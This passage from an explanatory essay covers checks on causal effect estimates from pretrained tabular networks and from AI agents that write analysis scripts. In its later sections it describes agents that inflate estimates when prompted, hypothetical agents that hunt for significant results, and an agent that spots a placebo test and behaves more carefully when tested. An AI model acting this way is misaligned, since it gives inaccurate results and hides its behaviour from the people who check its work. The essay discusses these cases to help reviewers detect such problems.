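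A trained network may be more useful inside a known formula than as a replacement for one. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) reports an error of 0.143 for a recent version of TabPFN combined with a doubly robust learner, compared with 0.208 for CausalPFN. In a harder setting, where identification depends on a variable through which the treatment acts, a neural network plugged into the textbook formula had an error of 0.227, while Do-PFN, the best of the three pretrained causal networks there, had 0.368. The first difference could be due to TabPFN being newer, but the second comparison doesn't involve TabPFN.

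### Margins of error for an average

Developers can simulate fresh datasets and count how often a network's intervals contain the true effect. In Balazadeh and colleagues' tests, CausalPFN's intervals for CATEs were reliable on the kinds of data it had trained on but far too narrow on other kinds. They fixed this by rescaling the network's uncertainty until its intervals contained observed outcomes at the right rate. This worked in their tests, but it relies on a pattern they observed rather than a theorem.

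Newer networks have related problems. *MediPFN* (2026), which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, calibrates its intervals on separate simulations, but its 95% intervals contained the true value 91.67% of the time when the composition of the test data shifted. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) covers treatments that change over time and reports the largest failures where overlap was poor, meaning that few people in the data had followed the treatment plan in question. *Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments* (2026) points out that overlap can never hold exactly when a dose can take any value in a range.

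Averages turned out to be worse than individual estimates. Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026), in *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models*, tested CausalPFN on 40 datasets of 4,802 people each. Its calibrated 95% intervals for the average effect contained the true value in only 8 of them. CausalPFN's code combines the uncertainty about each person as if the errors were independent, but a network that has misjudged the world tends to be wrong about everybody in the same direction. If the errors are normal, the intervals contain the truth with probability

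2Φ(1.96 × √(m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, k is the number of people, ρ is the correlation between the errors for two people, and m is the ratio of the variance the network reports for one person to its actual mean squared error. In these data m was 1.63, so the individual intervals were wider than necessary, and ρ was just 0.02. With 4,802 people the formula gives 20%, which matches what Schulman and colleagues observed.

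They found the cause by reading ordinary code and doing some algebra, without interpreting any of the network's parameters. Their repair adds a component that estimates the uncertainty for a whole group at once. Across 240 datasets, the intervals from its two versions contained the true average about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for CausalPFN's intervals.

*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) found a similar weakness in two simulated clinical scenarios with 1,000 patients. CausalPFN's intervals contained the true average effect 54.3% and 67.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% and 91.5% for TabPFN fitted separately to treated and untreated patients. Stith and colleagues note that the study may have used CausalPFN without calibration. That may not explain the low coverage, because uncalibrated intervals did better than calibrated ones in Schulman and colleagues' 40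 datasets, with 18 successes compared with 8.

### Tracing a network's estimate to individual people

Knaus's outcome weights require an outcome model whose predictions are weighted sums of observed outcomes, and the design of these networks doesn't ensure that. Similar weights may still exist. If the software standardises the outcomes before they reach the network and converts the answer back afterwards, doubling every outcome doubles the estimate. If the estimate also changes smoothly with the outcomes, Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions implies that it equals the sum of each outcome multiplied by the rate at which the estimate changes with that outcome. An analyst who has downloaded the network can calculate these rates.

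However, these rates are accurate only close to the actual data. Suppose an estimator returns the square root of the product of two outcomes. For outcomes of 4 and 9, it returns 6, and its rates of change with respect to them are 0.75 and 1/3. Multiplying each outcome by its rate and adding the results correctly gives 3 + 3 = 6. If the first outcome rises to 16, the estimator returns 12, but the old rates give 12 + 3 = 15. The rates could therefore show whose earnings matter most to an estimate, but they are less reliable for checking covariate balance.

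### Many AI agents, one dataset

An AI agent usually produces a script, which is more familiar. The script loads the data, drops some records and runs, say, a regression. Anyone can read and rerun it, but the analysis can vary when someone reruns the agent.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a quantity to estimate. Each agent had at most an hour and could choose how to clean the data, which covariates to include and which estimator to use. The agents ran on four language models released in 2025. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which summarises the results, the agents' effect sizes, p-values and conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams in earlier studies. Both the language model and the persona in the prompt shifted the results, even among methodologically sound analyses.

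An independent AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, so most of the disagreement was probably between analyses that looked defensible. This makes selective reporting easy. Someone who wants a particular answer can run fifty agents overnight and publish the one script that produces it, and a reviewer who checks only that script may find nothing wrong.

Small decisions in data preparation can also affect the results. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) gave six language models the same task and found that they could reach different conclusions, partly because of how their code sorted records and broke ties. For example, if a jobseeker started two courses on the same day, the sorting rule determines which counts as the first. These models wrote their code in one attempt, though, and an agent that can inspect its results might catch some of these problems.

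Evidence on how easily a prompt can bias an agent is mixed. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes two studies in which explicit prompts could make agents inflate their estimates, while hints about the expected direction had modest effects. The modest effect of hints is somewhat reassuring about accidental bias, but not about users who want a biased answer.

Newer models still estimate uncertainty poorly. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal tasks with known answers, found that interval coverage was the weakest point of every model it tested. GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 46% of the time. Across the models, 72% of the intervals that missed were centred in roughly the right place but too narrow. Each run included few tasks of this kind, so the percentages are uncertain, but a reviewer should still recalculate an agent's standard errors before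 relying on them.

### The agent's code and its reasons

An agent may report that it dropped the caseworker's rating because the rating was made after the course. In Lipton's terms, this is a post hoc explanation. The reason may be a good one even if it isn't what led the agent to drop the variable.

For many purposes that doesn't matter, because a reviewer can check the date of the rating and agree with the decision, whatever produced it. The history of the analysis matters more, because a script doesn't show whether the agent tried six other specifications and discarded them. A full log of the code the agent ran would show this, so the log should accompany the script, along with the prompt and the exact version of the language model. A company may later change or withdraw the language model, whereas a user can keep a copy of CausalPFN indefinitely.

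Agents also have an advantage over human teams because a researcher can start hundreds of them from the same point and record what they choose. *ForkSCOPE* proposes treating the logged choices as a sample of the possible analyses and measuring how much each choice contributes to the spread of results. A checklist drawn up in advance will miss some choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, about a third of 1,120 recorded items did not fit the researchers' categories, and one uncategorised decision changed a conclusion.

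### Which checks carry over

| Check | Pretrained network | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Date the covariates and justify each one | Unchanged | Unchanged, using the list in the code |
| Inspect overlap | Needs a separate propensity model | Unchanged |
| Test nuisance models on held-out people | Possible for outcome predictions; there may be no treatment model | Depends on the method the agent chose |
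| Calculate outcome weights and balance | At best an approximation | Depends on the method |
| Summarise the effect model | SHAP methods that need only predictions work; split counts do not exist | Depends on the method |
| Test predicted effects on a separate half of the data | Works, with doubly robust scores from other models | Works |
| Shuffle the treatment or plant an effect | Works, and takes little time | Works for the script; testing the agent requires new runs |
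| Change the seed | Little for the user to change | Rerun the agent as well as the script |

Adding a known effect to the data is a more informative test of a network than of a regression, because a network, unlike a correctly programmed regression, may not return the whole of an added $1,000. If Do-PFN shrank the added effect as much as it shrank the effects in the benchmark, its estimate would rise by only about $120. The test is also faster to repeat with CausalPFN. At the benchmark's pace, 200 reruns would take about an hour, compared with about 100 hours for the tuned double machine learning.

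The most revealing shuffle test for an agent repeats the whole analysis. The analyst shuffles the treatment in the raw data, gives the shuffled data to 200 fresh agents with the original prompt, and counts how many report an effect that is significant at the 5% level. If 60 do instead of about 10, the agents are searching for significant results or calculating their standard errors wrongly, even if each script looks reasonable. The test could miss the problem if an agent noticed that the treatment was unrelated to every covariate, guessed that the data were a placebo and became more careful. Shuffling only among people with similar propensity scores would make the placebo harder to detect, because it preserves most of the link between the covariates and the treatment.
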